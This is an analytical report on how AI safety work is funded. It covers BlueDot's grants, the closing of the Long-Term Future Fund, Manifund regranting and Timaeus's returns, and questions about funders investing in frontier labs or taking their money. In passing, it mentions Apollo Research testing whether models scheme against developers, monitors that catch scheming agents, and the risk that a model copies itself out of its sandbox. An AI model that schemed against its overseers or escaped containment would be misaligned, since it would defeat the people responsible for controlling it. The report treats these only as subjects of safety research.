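Most of BlueDot's grant money has gone to a small number of career transition grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, averaging about $7,200. According to Manifund, 1,181 of them were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. The other 95 were career transition grants, which averaged about $59,000 and accounted for 62 percent of the money.

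BlueDot's first 77 rapid grants came to a little over $50,000, or about $650 each, and mostly paid for computing and access to AI models for people who had taken or taught its courses. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* explains that staff came to see the grants as bets on talented people, and sometimes approached someone who hadn't applied. The limit is now $20,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days.

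In the 17 days to 1 November, BlueDot made 104 rapid grants, about six a day. With around 20 staff, most of whom have other jobs, it can't investigate each one deeply, so it relies partly on already knowing the applicants. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that people from its courses, or already active in AI safety or biosecurity, are more likely to succeed. Knowing the applicants makes decisions quicker and probably better, but relying on this favours people already connected to the field.

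Career grants come with more supervision. Recipients must work full-time on their career transition, send weekly updates and write a report at the end. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* generally rules out master's degrees and doctorates as too indirect, a view close to FLI's reasons for favouring faster work. Applicants have to show what the money would change, but not that they would stay out of the field without it. BlueDot counts it as a benefit if, for example, someone who would have moved anyway does so six months sooner.

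BlueDot can't send money to India or China, among other countries, so its list is no guide to what it thinks of researchers there.

A funder that makes many grants is more likely to fund a rare success. If one grant in a thousand launches an outstanding career, a funder that makes 33 grants has a 3 percent chance of at least one such success, and a funder that makes 1,276 has a 72 percent chance. But making more grants doesn't raise their average value. If an outstanding career is worth less than the cost of a thousand grants, BlueDot would lose value more reliably by making more grants.

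BlueDot has also begun to fund organisations. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 19 seed grants for new projects, worth $1.5m, and 11 media grants, worth $803,000. Manifund's total includes neither group. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, evidently also believes in early grants to individuals but prefers to have another organisation make them.

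The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is even more explicit about backing people instead of set projects. In September 2026 the investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years, or about €7m to €17m a year. Applicants at any career stage send a CV and a one- to three-page proposal. Suitable subjects include loss of control, cyber attacks, concentration of power and international agreements, so a strong candidate could work on almost anything in AI safety.

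GTR's parent foundation has made grants since 2023. Manifund names four recipients, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. All four are organisations, so they are weak evidence of how well GTR picks individuals.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made more than 820 early grants since 2017, worth just under $35m. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, totalling $5m to $6m annually. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2m. Its public database omits some older grants, but a second set of figures from EA Funds gives the same total for 2025, so the fall is real.

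The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them gives a personal account of why. Other funders had set up large programmes for research, career changes and policy, so the fund was less needed than in 2017. The managers also had other work that felt more valuable. Many of the grants that most excited this manager were awkward for CEA, which housed the fund and bore the legal risk.

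Those awkward grants went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. They took disproportionate time, and some put CEA's reputation at risk. The manager gradually began considering only grants CEA could handle comfortably. The manager thinks CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work under it. The fund's later grants therefore probably understate its managers' interest in policy and in unusual recipients. It is unclear how much of the 2025 decline came from this friction and how much from the managers' other commitments.

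The manager also doubts that full-time grantmakers are the best judges, because they spend little time building organisations or doing research and so rarely form the deep convictions needed to back an overlooked idea. The LTFF relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it funded.

EA Funds drew almost the opposite lesson. It credits the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time leader, and it hired Lowe Lundin, who used to run Astralis's AI grantmaking, to lead the LTFF's successor full-time. The two views are partly compatible. A practising researcher may be better at spotting a strange but promising idea, but a full-time officer is more likely to answer the applicant within a month, which may matter more to someone with no savings.

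| | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The long-term future, in practice mostly AI | AI, with biosecurity and nuclear risk only where AI is involved |
| Decisions | Part-time managers | Full-time head, with part-time advisers |
| Applications | Open to individuals and new projects | The same, at any time |
| For-profits and policy-adjacent work | Eligible, but with growing difficulty | Still eligible, while CEA works on smoother procedures |
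| Reports | Last full report covers the period to March 2024 | Quarterly, with the first due by the end of 2026 |

The new fund may also fund work on digital sentience and on what a flourishing future would look like, though it expects to make few such grants. Its seed money of about $0.9m would pay for 36 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. The LTFF's managers set aside the other $2.8m for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons.

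The managers dropped the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If they are right, donors can learn little about its successor from nine years of LTFF grants. Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 but has not yet evaluated the new fund, which had published no grants by 1 November.

### Manifund: individual judgement in public

Manifund gives each regrantor a budget and lets them decide alone which grants to make. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1m, to 201 projects since the programme began in 2023. In the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2m.

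The list is much odder than a committee would produce. It includes $10,000 for a musical about AI safety, $100,000 for a feature film about humans gradually losing influence to AI, and $80,000 for work on acausal interactions, in which agents who can't communicate still take account of each other's likely decisions. Leo Gao, who makes $10,000 grants with Manifund's help, describes his approach as "ruling thinkers in not out".

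In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund defends part-time grantmakers by pointing to diminishing returns. It argues that most people know of only a few excellent opportunities, through their work or friends, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible for a field as small as AI safety, but only while regrantors keep to what they know well. Regranting also gives an advantage to people who know a regrantor.

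#### The reasons for Forethought

Forethought, which studies how the world should navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or about 18 percent of the cycle's money. Three of them gave most of it, for somewhat different reasons:

- Neel Nanda, who had asked Forethought to apply, gave $200,000. He values it mainly for high-level strategic thinking about what the world should do.
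- Ethan Perez gave $100,000. He wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research and had led him and some of his collaborators to areas they hadn't considered.
- Alexandra Bates gave $50,000. She admired the work and thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money.

When grantmakers publish their reasons, another donor can reject one and still accept the rest. Someone who doubts that strategy papers influence governments might discount Nanda's reason but still be convinced by Perez's report that the papers changed what researchers did. SFF's published totals don't include reasons, so when its Freedom recommenders gave PIBBSS a million dollars, outsiders could only guess why.

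Forethought is a poor example of an early bet, though. Perez had already been using its research, so the regrantors were filling a funding gap at an existing organisation.

#### Overlooked or rejected

A small funder who finds a promising unfunded project has to ask whether large funders overlooked it or turned it down for good reasons. If 20 of 100 projects are excellent, and large funders support 16 of those and eight of the others, only four of the remaining 76 are excellent, or about 5 percent. If large funders had looked at none of the 100, 20 percent of the unfunded projects would be excellent.

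Some regrantors address this directly. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, he wrote that the funding system had overlooked it, so he wasn't funding something others had rejected. Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen supported Lightcone Infrastructure partly because they thought it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. That is a weaker reason by itself, since those funders know Lightcone well. A regrantor has to believe that those funders object to something other than the quality of the work, such as reputation.

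### Timaeus: from $143,000 to a share in $160m

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus. In August 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than most funders could.

| Date | Source | Amount |
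|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund regrantors and SFF | Not stated |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2m and $1.5m |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution, which Timaeus joined | $160m |

Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have. He also believes the regrantors' public support helped Timaeus win money from SFF, which would mean the regrantors influenced a larger sum than they gave.

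Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the grant like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160m, or $32m, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the first $143,000 would now be worth $7.6m, more than the $5.2m that Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

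The 20 percent is a guess, although Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right share is below about 14 percent, the stake is worth less than $5.2m. The calculation also assumes that donors buy the same share of the project each year, but ignores how new shares dilute earlier investors' stakes. If donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each bought a fifth of the project, the first backers would have kept 51 percent of their original stake, and their remaining share would be worth about $3.9m.

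A more basic problem with the 53-fold return is that it measures money raised, which is a cost. Coefficient's grant shows that it expects Resolution to do a lot of good, but the return would be the same if Resolution achieved nothing.

Richardson, in a review written for Manifund called *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thinks Timaeus would probably have found other funding without Manifund. If so, Manifund mainly gave it a head start of a few months. Manifund replies that months matter, and points to a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates AI research. But a later delay in hiring or fundraising could use up a head start gained in 2023 before then.

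Even so, the case supports part of the theory. The regrantors backed Timaeus about two years before Coefficient Giving gave it millions, and one of them based the decision on private knowledge that a large funder would have struggled to get.

### AISTOF: one person and urgent gaps

AISTOF also relies on individual judgement, but explains far less in public. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to pool donors' money and fill urgent funding gaps. With about one full-time employee, it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, or roughly four a month. Manifund expects it to give away $40m in 2026, which would be about $770,000 a week.

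This arrangement lets Zhang make grants quickly because he doesn't have to persuade colleagues first. That helps a research group that will miss payroll next month and can't wait for a committee that meets once a quarter. It also means nobody on the staff can catch his mistakes, whereas Longview requires at least two people to think a grant exceptional. AISTOF has no open application process either, though Manifund suggests that people seeking AISTOF funding post a proposal on Manifund's platform.

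Most of AISTOF's grants are not itemised. Its Manifund account shows 17 grants worth $1.75m in 2025 and 28 worth $2.77m in the first ten months of 2026. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety funding, lists AISTOF's total giving as $15m in 2025 and $25m in 2026, so the account covers only about a ninth of the money. The itemised grants in Trace account for 9 percent of the $47m it attributes to AISTOF since 2023. Trace's totals are partly guesses, because AISTOF says only that it has raised more than $30m.

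The public grants average about $100,000, but $47m over about 150 grants would average more than $300,000, so the undisclosed grants are probably larger. Two known recipients, the Alignment Project and Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inside of AI models, suggest an interest in technical research. This fits Coefficient Giving's remark that AISTOF had funded some of the technical work that Coefficient Giving was slow to value. But two recipients are a poor guide to about 150 grants, and Zhang may spend much of the rest on policy or field-building.

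### Success stories and missing failures

Early-stage funders expect many of their grants to fail. EA Funds tells donors that most of its grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional "home run" will make up for the rest. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme.

A few successes would justify a programme with a high failure rate if they were worth more than the whole programme cost and wouldn't have happened without it, and if the failures did no harm. Each of these conditions needs evidence, and the successes on Manifund's list meet them to very different degrees.

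Rob Long is one of the better examples of backing someone early. In October 2023 a regrantor, Joel Becker, gave him $7,200, almost exactly BlueDot's average grant. The money paid for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Long might have founded Eleos without the grant.

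Apollo Research is a weaker example of early funding, because it had already received about $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023. Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return by comparing the grant with money that Apollo raised later.

Success stories are also easy to find in a long list of grants. If 1 percent of BlueDot's 1,276 grants went to people who would have done something remarkable anyway, BlueDot would have about 13 success stories to report even if its money had made no difference.

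Richardson's review is more useful because it includes grants that Manifund thought less suitable. It praises the grants to Timaeus, to the newsletter ChinaTalk and to a survey of AI safety research, which came to $189,200 in all. It questions three others worth $550,000:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark. Richardson worried that it might speed up AI, because developers can train models on the same kind of problems that researchers use to test them.
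- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Hendrycks disputed its inclusion, since the project had launched only two weeks before.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its leaders' experience, while Gleave stood by the grant.

Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, stressed that these three grants weren't necessarily bad. They went to established organisations, so they did little to show why a donor should use regrantors. The review therefore gives no failure rate, and Richardson says he has low confidence in his own views. Chen noticed that the grants tended to be large and to come from a single, very busy regrantor. Richardson, by contrast, thinks the programme works best when regrantors give smaller amounts to many projects.

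Measuring a failure rate properly requires following up with every recipient, or a random sample, including the ones who don't reply. That can be hard. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Scott Alexander asked the recipients of his small grants, most of them outside AI safety, what had happened after one and three years. Many hadn't answered, partly because his request had gone to their spam folders. If 60 of 100 recipients reply and 30 of them report success, the true success rate could be from 30 to 70 percent, and people whose projects collapsed are probably less likely to reply.

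BlueDot is well placed to do better, because everyone who receives a rapid grant must send it a short report within 60 days of finishing. BlueDot could publish how many recipients completed their projects, how many still worked on AI safety a year later, and how many it had lost touch with.

### What grantmaking.ai's first round tested

A $1m round in July 2026 produced clearer figures, though about demand rather than results. The donor Anton Makiievskyi funded the round, which ran on grantmaking.ai, a new public database of AI safety projects that Manifund houses. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applicants could ask for $5,000 to $50,000, most of each application was public, and anyone could comment. The organisers also planned to give the best commenters $100,000 to regrant, to find new judges.

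| Stage | Applications | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 438 | 75% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

If all 33 funded projects came from the endorsed group, another 58 had a reviewer's support but got no funding. Funding them at the round's average of about $30,300 per project would have cost $1.76m. This is fairly good evidence that small projects go without money even when knowledgeable people like them, although endorsing a project may be a weaker sign of support than being willing to fund it.

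Competition also seems to have grown. In their grant report *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues say that in the second half of 2021 the LTFF accepted 54 percent of the applications it did not reject at first glance. The comparable figure for grantmaking.ai is about 8 percent. The two rounds had different budgets and applicants, and AI tools have made applications much easier to write. Coefficient Giving now automatically filters out apparently AI-generated submissions to its call for founders.

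The round did not independently test regrantors' judgement, because its three reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, already make grants through Manifund. They brought similar tastes, including Leech's stated interest in "weird maybe-cool ideas" (Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*).

The organisers could still turn it into a good test of small grants by comparing, in a year or two, the 33 funded projects with the 58 that reviewers endorsed but didn't fund. If both groups had done equally well, the grants probably made little difference. The share of the 58 that had found money elsewhere would show how often a small grant merely replaces someone else's. The reviewers presumably chose the better projects, so the comparison would make the grants look somewhat more effective than they were, but it would be far more informative than another list of successes.

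### Training people or paying for the work

Classified by main activity, BlueDot's career grants are field-building, while many of its rapid grants pay for experiments that count as direct work. Field-building therefore accounts for between 62 and 100 percent of the $9.15m. The value of that spending depends on what the field lacks and how much time it has.

EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and grants for learning new skills, but too few organisations that can hire the people who complete them. If so, another career grant may train someone who then can't find a job in the field. BlueDot's seed grants partly address this, and a few of its career grantees may become founders, but the $1.5m for new projects is much less than the $5.65m for career changes.

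Time matters at least as much. Suppose a $60,000 career grant has a 20 percent chance of adding a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and the researcher needs a year to become useful. The same money could pay an existing researcher who costs $120,000 a year for six months of work, starting immediately.

| Years until dangerous AI | Expected work from the career grant | Work from paying an existing researcher |
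|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 3.5 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 0.5 years |

With these invented numbers, field-building comes out ahead of direct work if dangerous AI is more than three and a half years away. But the example makes field-building look too good, because it leaves out the new researcher's salary after the grant ends. If billions of dollars are about to arrive, as EA Funds expects, that salary will be easy to fund, and researchers will be what's scarce. If the money doesn't come, a funder should count the later salary as part of the cost, and direct work looks better.

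Two of Manifund's fastest and best outcomes give a rough idea of the delay. Long's grant led to a published evaluation of a frontier model in under two years, and Timaeus took almost three years from its first grant to its merger with Resolution. A similar success from a grant made in late 2026 would arrive in 2028 or 2029, and an ordinary one would arrive later. BlueDot's other kind of grant, a few thousand dollars for an experiment that can start next week, makes more sense for someone who expects dangerous AI before then.

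#### When trained people join the labs

Critics of field-building also object that it trains people for the companies causing the danger. Someone who learns to test and modify AI models for safety research gains skills that frontier labs pay well for, and may end up making models more capable. Organisations can change direction in the same way. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch, which AI safety donors had long supported, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

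Funders have only limited protection against this. BlueDot asks applicants how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, and takes back unspent money if they find a full-time job. Neither measure binds anyone after the grant ends. Manifund argues that regranting helps because it creates new independent organisations "instead of concentrating talent within AI labs" (Manifund). Independent organisations give people somewhere else to work, though Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been lab employees.

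A programme's harm depends on how it changes people's careers, so counting the grantees who join labs is not enough to measure it. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 go into safety work and five into capabilities work because of the programme. It does net harm only if each extra capabilities researcher does more than four times as much harm as an extra safety researcher does good. People who would have joined a lab anyway don't count against the programme. It should also get credit for drawing people away from capabilities work, which Harms values highly.

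Labs already attract many able applicants, so one more may not speed them up much. But the safety field is much smaller, and a few exceptional people who leave it could do more harm than the average suggests.

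## Investing in frontier labs, taking their money or refusing it

Money moves between AI safety and the frontier labs, as people do. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Macroscopic have all invested in Anthropic, the labs pay for some safety research, and lab employees may soon be among the field's largest donors. A funder worried about the race between labs can buy shares and give away the profits, accept the labs' money for research, refuse it, or pay for scrutiny of the labs that requires their consent. Tallinn has invested in labs, given money to their research fund and offered a prize for such scrutiny.

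### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Anthropic launched in 2021 with $124m, and the newsletter Thoughts in Between named Tallinn and Moskovitz among its investors. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, later renamed Macroscopic, and Eric Schmidt also invested, so the people behind four AI safety funders became part-owners of the same lab.

Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His reasons have shifted over the years. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he had put more than $100m into more than 100 start-ups. On physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said he also invests to have a voice in a company, and stays a small investor to avoid speeding it up.

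Those aims conflict. A small stake displaces little money from careless investors and brings little influence, and the displaced investors can fund a rival lab instead. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first round, which is hard to reconcile with always being a small investor, even if others supplied most of the money.

By Tallinn's own account, the argument that investing gives him a voice has weakened. In the Manifold interview, Hsu asked whether he had contributed to Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back the release of its Mythos model. Tallinn said he had played no direct part. He explained that each stakeholder has less say as the company and its board grow, and that events move too fast for someone who lives elsewhere to follow.

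Tallinn argues that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies should do best. Philanthropists call this kind of investing mission hedging, and it can work even if the shares return no more on average than other investments. In the following example, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does twice as much good if progress is fast.

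| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average value | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab shares | $35m | $5m | $20m | 37.5 |
| Ordinary shares | $20m | $20m | $20m | 30 |

The lab shares do 25 percent more good for the same average return, but only if the owner can sell them in time. If AI progresses so fast that the shares are still locked up when the money is needed, the good they do falls from 37.5 to 2.5. Tallinn acknowledges that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. A stock market listing would help if it happened before the money was needed.

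### The objection he concedes

When people say he helped create a dangerous company, Tallinn replies that Anthropic would have existed anyway. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he thinks that without him the company would have turned to venture capital firms from the start, perhaps at a better price.

He nonetheless admits that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. Suppose a lab needs $100m and ten like-minded investors each offer $10m. If one drops out, the other nine cover the gap within a week. If all ten drop out, the lab spends six months looking for money elsewhere. The ten investors together therefore sped the lab up by six months, even though no single cheque made a difference.

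Something like this may have happened with Anthropic. Tallinn says Moskovitz and FLI have in practice followed policies similar to his own. About a year after the first round, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500m of non-voting shares. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes. Venture capitalists could easily have replaced Tallinn alone, but it is much less certain that they would have replaced all these investors as quickly and on terms the founders liked.

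A computer scientist turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, and his refusal prompted Tallinn's admission. He doubts that functional decision theory applies to people at all, because they differ so much in their ethics, tolerance of risk and trust in others that one person's choice determines almost nobody else's. He declined to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

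The objection can rest on ordinary social influence rather than an exotic theory, though. Investors talk to one another and copy people they respect, so a well-known investor's decision influences others. They could also have agreed openly not to help start another lab. One critic thought they should have, while accepting that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and that the AI safety community would have lost its influence over them and the profits.

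An investor's reputation is also harder to replace than their money. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He also believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' demand for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right on both counts, he and Moskovitz helped the company in ways that other investors could not.

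Tallinn hesitated over the question of approval at the time and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. The same critic suggested a safeguard that would take little effort: investors could publish their worries about a company before buying its shares, so that engineers thinking of joining know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that he almost never has such worries about start-ups outside AI. That explains why other investors rarely think about the problem, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about worries over an AI lab.

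### What the labs' own fund pays for

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10m for safety research. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as donors alongside the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund's stated aims include independent research and standardised tests by third parties.

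Researchers have good reasons to take money from frontier labs. The labs can afford it, they are best placed to use a good test, and a grant lets researchers study the labs' models without joining their staff. If the researchers are free to publish, the source of the money may matter little.

In its second round, in December 2025, the fund gave just over $5m to 11 recipients, an average of about $455,000 each. The titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* fall into four groups.

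| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Biology and biological threats | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Cyber attacks | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
| Overseeing AI agents | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Attacks on models' safeguards | FAR.AI |

No title mentions legislation, liability or the conduct of an AI company. Toronto's project concerns "sanctioning" and "regulating", but among groups of AI agents. Nothing in the titles suggests that the round pays anyone to argue that the labs should not build their products, or that a law should stop them. It does pay for research that may expose faults in those products, which could embarrass a member of the Forum. FAR.AI might find that a company's safeguards are easy to defeat, and Apollo is building monitors to catch agents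 that scheme.

The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content, so a lawyer who wanted to draft a liability bill could not apply under any of them. Reviewers could therefore judge more than 100 proposals fairly and still fund no policy work. The omission may be innocent, since this is a research fund and may leave policy work to others.

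A funder's commercial interest can be easier to see in the rules of a smaller programme. Mercor, which finds experts to help train AI models, announced a $5m safety fund in September 2026. Manifund notes that small start-ups may apply only if they don't sell AI training data. The rule keeps Mercor from funding its competitors, however good their safety work is.

The labs' fund has also become less independent of its sponsors. The Frontier Model Forum previously said that an outside organisation, Meridian Prime, administered it independently. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. As of the start of November 2026, it had announced no new recipients that year.

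The companies also support research through programmes run by others. OpenAI, for example, provides about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project. A government institute runs the selection, so a sponsor has less control over the research subjects than it has in a fund run by its own industry body.

### Giving by lab employees

Donations from lab wealth may soon be far larger than a $10m fund. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the current wave of fortunes would create $370bn in new philanthropic assets, mostly from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The figure covers more than one company and includes money not held by employees, and the money could go to any cause, so it is not a forecast of what Anthropic's employees will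 give.

But even a small share would change AI safety. If donors gave away a tenth of the assets each year, that would be $37bn, the bottom of the range that EA Funds cites. One percent of that would be $370m a year, more than twice what the smaller funders moved in 2025.

Donations from lab employees have some advantages over donations from the labs. The company has no right to direct the money, the donors often understand the technical problems well, and some of them joined a lab because they were worried about AI. An Anthropic engineer could support a group that wants Anthropic regulated more strictly, while it would be awkward for a corporate giving department to do the same.

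But the donations depend on the company's success. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same handful of companies. If donors have promised a charity lab shares worth $5m, a law that halves the share price would cost the charity $2.5m. Campaigning for that law would mean asking its donors to become poorer and cutting its own budget, and its staff can see this without anyone threatening the charity.

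By Tallinn's reasoning, such a loss would be tolerable if it came when AI progress was slowing and safety work was less urgent. But a lab's shares can also fall for other reasons, such as a price war with a rival, and the charity would then lose money while AI advanced as fast as ever.

Much of the new money may never reach smaller funders. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the main channels for the money. A confrontational group that Coefficient turns down would get money from employees only if some of them gave to it directly or through a platform such as Lightcone Commons.

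### What Astralis refuses

Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, which should help its grantees appear independent in Europe and China. Manifund reports that Astralis is also considering a programme on oversight of AI companies. Accepting donations from those companies' staff would weaken its position as a funder of that work.

Astralis refuses donations from the companies' employees as well as from the companies, which has greater drawbacks than refusing only the companies' money. An engineer who disagrees with their employer can't give to Astralis, although such a gift would hardly be a sign of capture. The benefit is that the rule is simple enough for outsiders to understand. If Astralis accepted donations only from employees with the right motives, it would have to judge each donor's motives, and a suspicious official would have to trust its judgement.

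The rule, as Manifund describes it, covers companies and employees but not shareholders. An outside investor with $1bn in lab shares has far more to lose from strict regulation than an engineer with $1m, yet seems free to donate. A policy on shareholders would be harder to enforce, because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google and Microsoft. No single donor dominates Astralis's funding, so it can at least risk offending any one of them.

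Funders that refuse money will probably have to give up more of it in future. Astralis hopes to make $100m of grants in 2027, and the donors it has ruled out may be the easiest new ones to find.

### Giving shares to a malaria charity

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Coefficient wants its AI policy funding to be free of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect.

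AMF says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is uncertain. The investments appear to be separate from the $212m grant to AMF for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August.

This removes the most obvious conflict, since nobody at Coefficient or Good Ventures gets richer if a company succeeds. But Coefficient can still keep a weaker interest through funging, because it already gives AMF large sums. If AMF's shares gain $100m in value and Coefficient then cuts its own future grants to AMF by $50m, it has $50m more to spend elsewhere, so in effect it has kept half of its interest in the company. It could avoid this by deciding its grants to AMF without regard to the shares, but that would mean ignoring how much money AMF needs.

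The arrangement also has the drawback that if AI advances quickly and the companies prosper, the gains pay for bed nets, which save lives but don't make AI safer. Under Tallinn's policy, the gains would be available for AI safety when he thinks it needs money most. Coefficient can more easily give up that hedge because Good Ventures has a large fortune from other sources and Coefficient is recruiting more donors.

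Neither policy addresses older holdings. Coefficient's default applies to companies that it and Good Ventures invest in, and Manifund's summary of the announcement doesn't mention what Moskovitz bought in 2021.

### A prize for inspections between labs

The fourth position is to work with the labs to check them. SFF is offering a prize for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections, in which frontier labs help inspect one another under an independent supervisor. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model is released, such as a leak from the lab or a model that copies itself out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test it.

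The prize is worth between $5m and $20m. Tallinn will give at least $5m and add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5m, so $10m from others would bring the total to $20m. There is no deadline or formal application, but organisers can ask SFF in advance whether their plan would qualify. SFF will also consider grants to help set up an inspection.

A rival's engineers know enough to find a subtle flaw in a frontier lab's security, which few people outside the labs do, and they have a competitive reason to look hard. But a lab won't show its secrets to a rival, so the independent supervisor has to decide what the visitors may see and report. The competitive motive could also fail, because two labs that inspect each other every year may both learn that a gentle report earns one in return. The supervisor would need the power to publish serious findings, or at least to pass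 them to a regulator.

Even $20m is trivial to a frontier lab, so the money can't persuade a company that doesn't want visitors to accept them. It could pay for legal and technical preparation that an interested company wouldn't otherwise get round to, and give people inside the labs a reason to raise the idea. Whether that is enough depends on how constrained the labs are.

Tallinn has become slightly more hopeful about this. He told Manifold that the companies have had little free will, because each must release its best model quickly to keep revenue and investment coming. He called Anthropic's delay of Mythos the first serious counterexample, and hoped that one company's restraint would ease the pressure on the rest. He also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called in January for some kind of slowdown. A mutual inspection would suit such companies, since each would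 learn whether its rival was really being cautious.

He still supports outside pressure. He said his strategy is shifting towards building public demand for rules, because efforts to persuade legislators haven't got far with the present US administration. The prize and the campaigns could support each other, since labs that expect strict laws have more reason to show that they can check themselves. The two could also conflict if a few undemanding inspections persuaded legislators that no law was needed.

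### Whether financial ties predict grants

A comparison of the main cases only partly supports the simple conflict-of-interest theory that funders with a stake in the labs avoid grants that would hurt those labs.

| Funder | Tie to frontier labs | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, mainly through SFF | Invested in Anthropic and DeepMind | Campaigns for strict limits, scrutiny of labs, safety research |
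| Macroscopic | Has invested in labs, including Anthropic | Cooperative AI, AI welfare, policy research |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic; joint call with Google DeepMind | Academic research |
| AI Safety Fund | Four companies are donors | Tests and monitoring of models |
| Astralis | Refuses money from labs and their employees | Policy work and field-building |
| FLI | Refuses money from Big Tech and AGI companies | Campaign to prohibit superintelligence |

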